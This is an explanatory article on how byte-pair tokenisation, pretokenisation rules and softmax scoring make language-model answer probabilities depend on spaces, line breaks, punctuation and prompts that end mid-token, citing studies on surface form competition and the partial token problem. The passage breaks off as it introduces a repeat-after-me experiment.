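# How Tokenisation Makes Language-Model Policies Sensitive to Whitespace, Punctuation and Other Small Formatting Differences

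## How text becomes tokens and tokens become probabilities

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, and the model assigns probabilities to sequences of these tokens. A token is often a word together with the space before it, but it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark, a line break or a run of spaces. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that users mostly don't know about tokenisation and expect the model to take in a string of characters and return another.

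Tokenisation matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities, because small changes in formatting change the tokens. "Paris", "Paris." and "Paris" followed by a line break are the same answer to a person, but they are three different token sequences, and the model need not give them equal probabilities. Texts like these, which differ in whitespace, punctuation or similar surface form but have the same meaning, are format variants. Different token sequences can also produce the same string. This is easy to confuse with format variation but has a different cause.

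### The vocabulary and the two halves of a tokeniser

Every tokeniser has a vocabulary, a fixed list of the tokens that the model can read and emit. Each entry has an integer ID. The model uses the ID only to look up a vector of numbers, and then computes with the vector. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 tokenisers whose vocabularies ranged from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

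The encoder turns text into tokens and the decoder turns tokens back into text. Decoding only requires looking up the string for each token ID and joining the strings. Encoding is harder because a sentence can be split in many ways, and the encoder must produce just one of them.

### Byte-pair encoding

The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data-compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which at the time were limited to vocabularies of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled names and German compounds outside them poorly. Virtually all current large language models use BPE, according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026).

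The developer builds the vocabulary once, in advance, from a large sample of text. The software splits the sample into rough pieces (words, numbers, punctuation, whitespace) and breaks each piece into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. The software then counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it appears, adds that token to the vocabulary, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, and produces a list of the merges in the order it made them.

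Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example that starts from characters instead of bytes and adds a special mark to the end of each word. With the sample words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first four merges join "r" with the end mark, "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", and "e" with the marked "r". These merges can also encode "lower", which is not in the sample, as "low" plus a word-final "er".

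Encoding a new text replays the list. In the version that Hayase and colleagues set out, the steps are these:

1. Split the text into rough pieces, the pretokens.
2. Break each pretoken into bytes.
3. Go down the merge list from the top. Wherever the two halves of a merge stand side by side within the pretoken, join them, starting with the leftmost match.
4. At the bottom of the list, write out the tokens of all the pretokens in order.

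BPE applies merges in the order of its list, rather than looking for the longest match or for sensible word parts. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose tokeniser researchers still use as a standard example. GPT-2 has tokens for both "Th" and "ing", yet it encodes "Thing" as "T" plus "hing". The merge that makes "hing" comes before the one that makes "Th", so the "h" is no longer available to join the "T". Most ordinary words avoid such splits, because 75 to 90 percent of pretokens end up as a single token, a figure that Schmidt and colleagues take from earlier work.

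### Spaces, line breaks and punctuation

Most of the sensitivity to formatting starts in step 1. The splitting rule is a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and no merge can cross the boundaries it sets. The rule therefore limits which tokens can exist, as *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains.

Schmidt and colleagues describe the rule that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. It has seven alternatives and applies the first one that fits at each position in the text. The table gives some of their examples, with ␣ for a space and ↵ for a line break.

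| Text | Pretokens | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| ␣Hello␣world | "␣Hello", "␣world" | A space goes with the word after it |
| a␣␣b | "a", "␣", "␣b" | A run of spaces gives up its last space to the next word |
| ␣12 | "␣", "12" | Digits take no leading space |
| 1234567 | "123", "456", "7" | Digits go in threes from the left |
| (can't | "(can't" | A bracket can join the word after it |
| ␣%↵ | "␣%↵" | Punctuation keeps the line breaks that follow it |
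| ␣↵␣↵↵ | "␣↵␣↵↵" | Whitespace that ends in a line break stays whole |

The convention in the first row has the widest consequences. In GPT-type tokenisers, a single space is attached to the word after it, a common convention that *Pruned BPE* (2026) also adopts. A common word therefore tends to have two tokens, one with the space and one without. In GPT-2, "the" is token 1169 and "␣the" is 262; "one" is 505 and "␣one" is 530. The encoder uses the bare form at the start of a text or after a line break, and the spaced form in the middle of a sentence. A prompt that ends in a space causes problems because the natural next token would have included that space.

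Single letters work the same way. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a byte-level BPE vocabulary in the style of OpenAI's (*LLBPE*, 2026). In Llama 3.1, the letter D is token 35, and D with a leading space is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows both appearing in one multiple-choice question. The D that starts a line in the list of options is token 35, while the D that follows "Answer:" and the usual space is token 423. The model has a separate vector for each token, so any connection between them has to come from training.

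The GPT-4 rule splits a run of spaces before a word, attaching the last space to the word and grouping the rest into a separate pretoken. In an example from *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), four spaces between "Hello" and "world" become one pretoken of three spaces and another containing the fourth space and "world". Such runs are rare in prose but common in Python, where indentation is part of the program's meaning, and a four-space indent before a word is split the same way. The paper suggests that this may make coding harder and proposes a rule that keeps such runs whole, but notes the need for more experiments.

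Whether a run of whitespace becomes a single token depends on the vocabulary, and developers have sometimes added such tokens by hand. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a tokeniser with a token for every run of up to 24 spaces, so that source code uses fewer tokens. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) reports that the first 1,395 merges of Google's Gemma tokeniser consist entirely of runs of line breaks, then tabs, then spaces. It concludes that somebody added them manually, since BPE would not have learned them in that order.

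The tokenisation of line breaks can also depend on what comes after them. If a text ends with "Hi," and two line breaks, GPT-2's encoder returns one token for the pair, number 628. Vieira and colleagues show that if the letter "I" follows, the encoder returns two separate line-break tokens, each number 198. The cause is the same as with the spaces: when other text follows a run of whitespace, GPT-2's rule separates the last whitespace character so that it can be joined to the next word if possible. A space can be joined to a word but a line break can't, so the second line break becomes a separate token.

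Neighbouring punctuation marks often become a single token. For example, a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark is token 526 in GPT-2. GPT-4o's rule puts a full stop and the line break after it in the same pretoken, so they can also become one token. A full stop at the end of a line may therefore be encoded as a different token from one in the middle of a paragraph. GPT-2's rule always puts the full stop and the line break in separate pretokens. It also keeps a space together with the number after it and does not split numbers into three-digit groups.

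*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* observes that earlier splitting rules came with little empirical justification, and the tests it cites had mixed results. One group found that a rule allowing only a space in front of a word, and no bracket or other mark, performed better than the GPT-4 rule with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but the difference was no longer significant at 80,000. It seems fair to treat the rules as conventions. The effect of a given space or line break therefore depends on the tokeniser, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

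### Canonical and non-canonical encodings

The encoder always returns the same sequence of tokens for a given text. That sequence is the text's canonical encoding, and any other sequence that decodes to the same text is a non-canonical encoding.

GPT-2 again has a simple example. Its vocabulary contains "th" (400) and "e" (68), and a decoder that receives 400 followed by 68 writes out "the". But an encoder that receives "the" returns the single token 1169. So 1169 is canonical, and 400, 68 is not. Vieira and colleagues turn this into a test: decode the tokens, encode the resulting text, and see whether the original tokens come back. In symbols, with τ for the encoder and κ for the decoder,

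κ(τ(text)) = text always holds, while

τ(κ(tokens)) = tokens holds only if the tokens are canonical.

Even a phrase as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds of non-canonical encodings, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Developers train models on the encoder's output, so the training data normally contains no non-canonical encodings. Models still assign these encodings some probability, so one text has many encodings with different probabilities.

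The strings "the" and "␣the" differ by one character, and each has its own canonical encoding. Format variants are likewise different strings with their own canonical encodings, so a model that never produced a non-canonical token would still treat them as distinct.

### From scores to probabilities

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a vector h that summarises the context. The last layer holds one vector wᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary, and the inner product of the two is that token's score, or logit:

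zᵢ = h · wᵢ

*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) already describes the calculation in this form, with whole words in place of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields 100,000 logits at every step. In Llama 3.1, for example, tokens 35 and 423 have separate logits.

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

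The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), which depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, regardless of the other logits. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token. If the third logit in the toy example rises from 0 to 2, the first token's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.422 even though its own logit is unchanged. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and non-canonical sequences therefore have nonzero probability too.

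Hayase and colleagues report that OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives "␣world" a probability of about 0.03 after "Hello". The rest of the vocabulary shares the other 0.97.

### From single tokens to whole completions

A completion is the token sequence that the model produces after a prompt, up to a special end-of-text token. To generate one, the software draws a token from the softmax distribution, appends it to the context, computes a new distribution, and carries on until it draws the end-of-text token. The probability of the completion is then a product. With x for the prompt and y for a completion of n tokens y₁ to yₙ,

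p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) × p(end | x, y)

This is the chain rule of probability, called the autoregressive factorisation in this setting, and it is exact. Each factor is one softmax output, computed from the prompt and all the tokens so far.

The last factor, which is easy to forget, makes the product the probability that the model outputs y and then stops. Without it, the product is the probability that the output begins with y.

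Long products of numbers below one soon become too small to handle comfortably, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(end | x, y)

Each token adds a negative amount to the completion's log-probability, and a total closer to zero means a more likely completion. The model's original training uses the same quantity. The loss at each position is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next (*Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, 2023), and the loss for a whole string is the sum or average of these losses.

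In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its outputs. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, defines the language model as a policy, written π(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible completion y of a prompt x. If the end-of-text token counts as the last token of y, π(y | x) is exactly the product above. The policy is a distribution over token sequences, and its definition includes no term for what a completion means.

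In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the prompt `"In the kingdom of the blind, the` and chose the most likely token at each step. The output was ` one-eyed man is king."`, which is seven tokens. The token IDs and the first probability below are real, but the other probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

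| Token | ID | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣one | 530 | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| - | 12 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| eyed | 18834 | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| ␣man | 582 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| ␣is | 318 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| ␣king | 5822 | 0.85 | −0.163 |
| ." | 526 | 0.30 | −1.204 |
| end of text | | 0.02 | −3.912 |

The first seven probabilities multiply to 0.169, the chance that the output starts with these tokens. Multiplying by the end-of-text probability gives 0.0034, the chance that the output is the proverb and nothing else. The logs of all eight probabilities add up to −5.69, and exp(−5.69) is 0.0034.

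Halving the value in any row halves the total, so the row for the full stop and quotation mark counts as much as the row for "king". The four spaces in the completion are part of the tokens for "one", "man", "is" and "king", so they have no rows of their own and the model assigns them no separate probabilities.

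## Why two versions of the same answer get different probabilities

Suppose a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:" and the correct option is B. The model can continue with "␣B" as a single token, with "B" without the space, or with a line break and then "B". A person would mark all three correct, but the model assigns each a separate probability, and one can easily be several times as likely as another.

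### Competition inside the softmax

Each variant starts with a different token, which has its own logit. Softmax computes probabilities from these logits alone, with no term that groups "␣B" with "B". The two are therefore separate outcomes, just as "␣B" and "␣C" are, and any probability assigned to "B" is unavailable to "␣B".

Pairs like this fill a large part of most vocabularies. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted entries that differ only in whitespace, capitalisation or a plural ending. Their share ranged from 35 percent for Llama 2 to 46 percent for Claude 2.1. A word can have as many as six entries because it can be in lower case, capitalised or all in capitals, each with or without a leading space. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) found that cl100k, a vocabulary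 OpenAI released in 2022, stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. The forms of a word may also split differently. For example, "␣together" can be one token while "together" without the space is "to" plus "gether".

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. In logarithms, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows, the gap between tokens a and b is

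log pₐ − log p_b = zₐ − z_b = h · (wₐ − w_b)

This quantity is the log-odds of a against b. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the difference between the two output vectors is fixed once training ends, so the context can change the log-odds only through h. The context still changes them a good deal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, where the form without a space is usually natural after an opening quotation mark, while the spaced form may be natural in the middle of a sentence.

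### How training sets the gap

The derivative of the training loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability minus one if that token came next in the text, and just its probability otherwise. A training step moves against the derivative, so it pushes up the logit of the token in the text and pushes down all the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

Suppose the training text has "␣B" after "Answer:". The training step lowers the probability of both "␣C", the wrong answer, and the bare "B", the right answer in another format, because the loss does not distinguish between them.

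Over many examples, these pushes balance when each token's probability equals the fraction of times it came next. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call a model that reaches this point an ideal estimator, because it recovers the distribution that produced the data. If "␣B" follows a context six times as often as "B", the log-odds of "␣B" over "B" settle at ln 6, or about 1.79. The same long context rarely appears twice in training data, so a real model's probabilities depend on frequencies across similar contexts.

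A model does not have to learn each variant from scratch. Schäfer and colleagues tested this by duplicating every entry of a 16,000-token vocabulary and choosing at random which copy to use at each position in the training text, so the two copies were perfect synonyms. A small GPT-style model needed about 17 percent more data to perform as well as one without the copies, but it did much better than a model that saw half the data, so what it learned from one copy evidently carried over to the other. The copies' input vectors also ended up similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The transfer was weakest for rare tokens. These models had around 100 million parameters, and a larger one with 370 million gave similar results, but the amount of extra data a modern model needs could be different.

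### Extra tokens and changed contexts

A longer variant of an answer can be either less or more likely than a shorter one. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one, but the size of the reduction depends on the token. A token with probability 0.99 lowers the log-probability by only 0.01, while a token with probability 0.30 lowers it by 1.20, so about 120 tokens of the first kind lower it as much as one of the second.

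Near-certain tokens are common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution as a language model reasoned step by step. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Most tokens had low entropy, and these were often word endings, pieces of code or parts of mathematical expressions. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same skew towards low entropy in two collections of mathematical reasoning, where only about one token in 200 had an entropy above roughly 1.6.

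A longer version of an answer can even be more likely than a shorter one. Suppose that after "␣B" a model gives probability 0.90 to a full stop and 0.10 to the end-of-text token, and that after the full stop it gives 0.99 to the end-of-text token. Given that the answer starts with "␣B", "B." then has probability 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, and "B" on its own has probability 0.10. The longer version is almost nine times as likely because the full stop is nine times as likely as the end-of-text token after "␣B", and the extra token lowers the longer version's probability by only 1%.

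Length does affect an answer's probability on average, and people who score answers often correct for it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain that raw log-probabilities may frequently favour the shortest option, and describe dividing the total by the number of tokens or bytes. Both corrections depend only on length, so they don't distinguish a surprising word from a predictable suffix.

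A formatting difference also changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, because each factor in the product depends on all the tokens so far. Adding a line break, for example, changes the context, which changes h and therefore the distribution over the letters. The bare "B" is the same token with the same output vector whether it follows the colon directly or a line break, but its probability can be low in one place and high in the other.

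### A worked example

In this invented example, a model's first token after "Answer:" has these probabilities: "␣B" 0.30, "B" 0.05, "␣C" 0.34, "C" 0.01, a line break 0.20, and everything else 0.10. If the first token is a line break, the next token is "B" with probability 0.75 and "C" with probability 0.05. For simplicity, an answer counts as complete once the letter appears.

| Form of the answer | B | C | Odds of B to C |
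|---|---|---|---|
| Space and letter in one token | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Letter alone | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Line break, then letter | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 15 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 |

The model answers B half the time and C a little over a third of the time. But the most likely single token is "␣C", so anyone who looks only at the top token will record the answer as C.

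Researchers who read answers from token probabilities handle this problem in different ways. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* takes the larger of the probabilities with and without a space. In the example, that rule still gives C, by 0.34 to 0.30. *TabSHAP* (2026), which uses language models to classify rows of data, adds the probabilities of tokens that it counts as equivalent, such as "Yes" and "␣Yes". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds the probabilities of four forms of each word, in lower case or capitalised and with or without a space. Adding the probabilities of the spaced and bare letters in the example produces a tie between B and C at 0.35 each. The remaining difference between them is the probability of reaching each letter after a line break, which a sum over first tokens leaves out.

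Summing first-token probabilities can also overstate a word's probability. When a form splits into several tokens, *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* uses the first one. If a tokeniser encodes "together" as "to" plus "gether", the total for "together" would include every continuation that starts with the token "to". Such splits aren't rare, as Land and Meister found 5,178 words in cl100k that are one token in one form and two or more in the other.

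### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may get a higher probability. They also report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

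Their correction divides the probability of an answer y after the question x by its probability after a short generic prompt from the same domain:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | domain prompt)

For these questions the domain prompt was "? the answer is:". An answer scores well if the question makes it much more likely than it would otherwise be, so a rare phrase isn't penalised just for being rare. The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, hence the name domain conditional PMI.

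To see when it works, we can split the probability of a string into the probability of its meaning and the probability of choosing that string to express it. The score then becomes

[P(meaning | x) / P(meaning | domain)] × [P(string | meaning, x) / P(string | meaning, domain)]

If the choice of string doesn't depend on the question, the second bracket equals one and competition between forms no longer affects the score. The first bracket still divides by how common the meaning is as an answer, which is unrelated to form. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low score.

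Holtzman and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 16 sets of questions. Their method came first or tied on 62 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. On the easier half of another science set, ARC, it lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent.

They also tried to remove the competition altogether. COPA is a set of questions about causes and effects, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed each question so that each option became a prompt and the model scored the same continuation after each one. In the original direction, "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability about 4 lower than "it was 3 AM", making it about 55 times less likely. In the reversed direction, the continuation was equally likely after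 either wording.

That is a striking example of how much a small change of form can lower an answer's probability, but the accuracy figures are less convincing. On the reversed questions, every scoring method tied except a baseline that ignores the prompt, which scored 50 percent, no better than chance. The paper takes the tie as evidence that competition had caused the differences between the other methods, but they had to tie because they can only disagree when the continuations differ. It is more informative to compare the accuracy of plain probability in the two directions. Reversing the questions improved it for four of the eight models, reduced it for three and left one unchanged.

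Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when the competition could change the prediction. The probability not assigned to the listed answers is the most that unlisted synonyms can hold. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers, giving all of it to the runner-up wouldn't change the winner. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the competition can't change the prediction. In the worked example above, with "␣B" and "␣C" as the listed answers, the remainder is 0.36 and the gap is only 0.04, so it could.

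Showing the model the answer options can shift its probability onto the listed forms, but this doesn't reliably improve accuracy. With lettered options and one solved example, the listed answers held nearly all the probability in all six models tested. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the rank correlation between the probability on the listed answers and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, two models with further training to follow instructions. It was −0.84 for OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, which had only been through next-token training. The PMI correction also generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models.

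In another of their measurements, on MMLU without solved examples, showing the options raised the average probability on the listed answers from 0 to 67 percent. Adding the question raised it by about another 3 points, but raised accuracy by about 12 points. This suggests that the list of options mostly affects which forms the model uses, while the question affects which answer it gives the most probability. Probability can therefore move onto the listed forms without changing how the answers rank.

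These models date from 2020 to 2022, but the underlying problem remains. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on English text and another of the same size on a Spanish translation, so that both had the same facts to learn from. The models scored almost the same on ARC's easier questions when they wrote out their answers (33.1 and 33.2 percent). When they were scored on the probabilities they gave to the listed answers, the English model was 5.3 points ahead. Dividing by the number of tokens widened the gap to 8.0 points, and a PMI correction only reduced it to 4.4.

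Their own method generates up to five paraphrases of every option and scores each option by its most probable wording. This brought the models closer together. In the worked example, taking the maximum would select C, while adding up the probabilities of each option's wordings would select B. They used the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model had learned the fact in any wording. Estimating how often a model will give an answer requires the sum.

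Deciding which strings to include in the sum can be difficult. Wagner and Abend ask where a string like "probably heads" belongs if the possible outcomes of a coin toss are heads and tails. Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automated tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. The decision is usually easy when strings differ only in spaces or line breaks.

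### Format frequency and answer odds

A model that predicts text well gives different probabilities to variants of the same answer when some variants are more common than others. If most documents put a space after "Answer:" and few put a line break there, a model that gave the two equal probabilities would have a higher training loss.

The differences between forms can also carry information. After their experiment with copied tokens, Schäfer and colleagues merged real near duplicates, such as "now" and "Now". This hurt about as much as removing 5 to 10 percent of the training data, whereas merging true equivalents should have helped slightly. A capital letter often marks the start of a sentence, and the "he" inside "breathe" has little to do with the pronoun "␣he".

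So the frequency of a format can reasonably vary. What should stay constant, for a question with a definite answer, is the odds between the answers within each format. Writing f for the format and a for the answer, this means

P(f, a | question) = P(f | question) × P(a | question)

For any format, the odds of B to C are then P(B | question) / P(C | question), because the format's own probability cancels. The worked example fails this test badly, with odds of 0.88, 5 and 15. Here is the same model with its format shares and answer totals unchanged, but with constant odds:

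| Form of the answer | Share of the format | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and letter in one token | 0.64 | 0.372 | 0.268 |
| Letter alone | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Line break, then letter | 0.16 | 0.093 | 0.067 |
| Total | 0.86 | 0.500 | 0.360 |

"␣B" is still more than ten times as likely as the bare "B", but this no longer changes which answer ranks first. B is more likely than C in every row, and "␣B" is now the most likely single token. Splitting probability between formats can reverse the order of two answers only if the split is different for each answer.

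Synonyms are harder to deal with than formatting variants, because some answers have more synonyms than others, whereas any answer can be written with a leading space or a line break. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model is asked who barks and gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. "Cat" comes first because the dog's total of 0.6 is split between two words.

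The softmax and the factorisation both allow a model to keep the odds constant, so if the odds shift with the format, the cause is what the model has learned. For single tokens, the odds stay constant if each output vector is the sum of a vector for the format and a vector for the letter. The format part then cancels in wₐ − w_b, so the log-odds of B against C are the same with or without the space. Output vectors typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is more than enough for a few letters and formats. For the line break, the model has to give "B" and "C" the right probabilities in the new context (0.465 and 0.335 in the second table), and the chain rule allows any values there.

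Some evidence suggests that ordinary training gets the totals about right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was correct. Base models, which have had only next-token training, were nearly always well calibrated. For example, when the largest group held 70 percent of the answers, it was right about 70 percent of the time. This was true whether answers were a word or phrase or full sentences, and model size made little difference.

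Their explanation is that if a model gave some meaning too much probability, scaling down the probabilities of all the strings that express it would lower the loss, and training tends to make such improvements when they are easy to learn. The loss can therefore affect a meaning's total probability even though it compares tokens one at a time. Many models further trained on instructions or preferences were overconfident. The result also concerns averages over many questions, so a well-calibrated model's odds could still vary between formats on a particular question.

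Some of that variation could be correct as a prediction of text. If the websites that put answers on a new line also have more reliable answer keys, then a line break is evidence that the next letter will be the right one. A model of those websites should shift its odds after the line break, but someone who asks a question wants the best answer regardless of the layout. This is an example of Wagner and Abend's distinction between matching a distribution and giving a correct response. *Mind the Gap* found that the odds do shift in practice. When it compared the option letters with one another within each format, the models' accuracy depended on whether the letters included the space.

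## When a prompt ends in the middle of a token

The proverb in the earlier worked example came from a prompt that ended in "the". Vieira and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the same prompt with a space added at the end. The token "␣one" had a probability of 0.98 after the original prompt. The added space became a token of its own, so the word had to come from "one" without a leading space, which had a probability of 5 in 10 million. The most likely continuation became "ills of the world are seen".

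This happens because the encoder always merged a single space before "one" into the token "␣one" in the training text, so GPT-2 had no examples of a lone space token followed by "one". A lone space token is therefore strong evidence that the next word is something else, however well "one" fits the sentence. This distortion is called the prompt boundary problem. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it the partial token problem because the prompt ends with part of a longer token.

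Trailing spaces are the best-known case, but many other endings have the same effect. In *The Art of Prompt Design*, Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) gave StableLM, a small open model, a prompt that ended in `<a href="http:`. The model continued with a space and then two slashes, which makes the address invalid. StableLM has a single token for "://", so a colon on its own makes two slashes less likely to follow. When the prompt ended in "http", the model wrote a valid address, though this ending still makes an "s" less likely because "https" is also a token. Lundberg and Ribeiro found that about 70 percent of the model's 10,000 most common tokens are the beginnings of longer ones.

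### Testing for the problem

A prompt and its continuation are safe if encoding them separately gives the same tokens as encoding them together:

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) = encode(prompt + continuation)

If the two sides differ, the encoding of the whole text usually has a token that spans the boundary, and the end of the prompt forces a split there. Xu and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.2 1B, with "␣natural␣language␣processin" as the prompt and "g" as the continuation. When the whole string is encoded at once, it ends in the single token "␣processing" and has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸. With the forced split, the same string has a probability of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 30 million times lower. After the prompt, the model assigns "g" a probability of 0.002.

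This test shows where distortion can occur, but how large it is depends on the model. Vieira and colleagues define the problem in terms of probabilities. If two continuations start with the same characters, moving those characters into the prompt should not change the ratio of the continuations' probabilities. GPT-2 fails this condition with "␣one" and "␣ills", since moving the space into the prompt reverses which is more probable.

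A continuation that stops inside a token has a similar problem. After "␣natural␣language", Llama 3.2 gives "␣processing" a probability of 0.788 and "␣processin" a probability of 0.0000135, although every text that begins with the first string also begins with the second. The lower figure leaves out all the outputs that use the single token "␣processing".

### Why more training doesn't remove it

Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* that no amount of extra training or data can remove this bias. In a follow-up paper, *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) show why with a simple example, in which texts contain only the letters A and B and the vocabulary has three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B". Suppose an A follows another A 70 percent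 of the time.

The encoder merges two neighbouring A's whenever it can, so a single "A" token appears only before a B or at the end of the text. After the prompt "A", the true probability that the next letter is A is 0.7, but a model that has learned the token sequences perfectly gives it a probability of zero. Zero is correct after the token "A", but the user wanted to know what follows the letter A. In a real model the softmax keeps the probability above zero, which is why GPT-2 gives 5 in 10 million.

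Developers can weaken the effect by varying the encoding during training, so that the model sometimes sees a word in smaller pieces. Lundberg and Ribeiro expect this to help, but the standard encoding is still the most common and some bias remains. DeepSeek randomly split some punctuation tokens while training its V3 model for this reason, though Xu and colleagues point out that it published no experiment isolating the effect of the splitting. They also warn that random splitting increases the number of tokens in a text and spreads a string's probability over more encodings.

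### How often ordinary prompts are affected

People writing prompts in English can mostly avoid the problem by ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space. A token doesn't normally run past the end of a word, because the space between two words is grouped with the second. Chat applications also put a special token between the user's message and the reply, and no ordinary token can span it.

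Chinese has no spaces between words, so a token can cover the end of one word and the start of the next. For example, 是一个 ("is a") is a single token in some vocabularies, and a prompt that ends in 是 stops inside it. German joins words into compounds, and a tokeniser may not split them where the words meet. *Eigelb* (egg yolk), from *Ei* and *gelb*, becomes "␣E", "igel" and "b". In code, runs of punctuation such as `():` often form one token.

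To find out how common this is, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia entries in each language and used separate software to find the word boundaries, including those inside German compounds. For code, they checked whether each punctuation mark ended inside a token. The table gives the percentage of boundaries that did not match a token boundary.

| Tokeniser | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
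| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 63.6 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 25.1 |

Having more Chinese tokens in the vocabulary doesn't necessarily help. Hunyuan has 45,131 and Llama 3 has 4,301, yet their rates are almost the same. The figures for code probably understate the problem for autocompletion, because a programmer can pause in the middle of a name as well as after a punctuation mark. English could also become more exposed if developers adopt tokenisers whose tokens span several words.

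### The repeat-after-me test

Xu and colleagues then measured how much this harms performance on a task with only one right answer. The prompt asked the model to repeat a given sentence and supplied the start of the repetition. That start ended either at a word boundary that fell inside a token or slightly earlier, at the nearest token boundary. A model that can copy text should do well on both versions.

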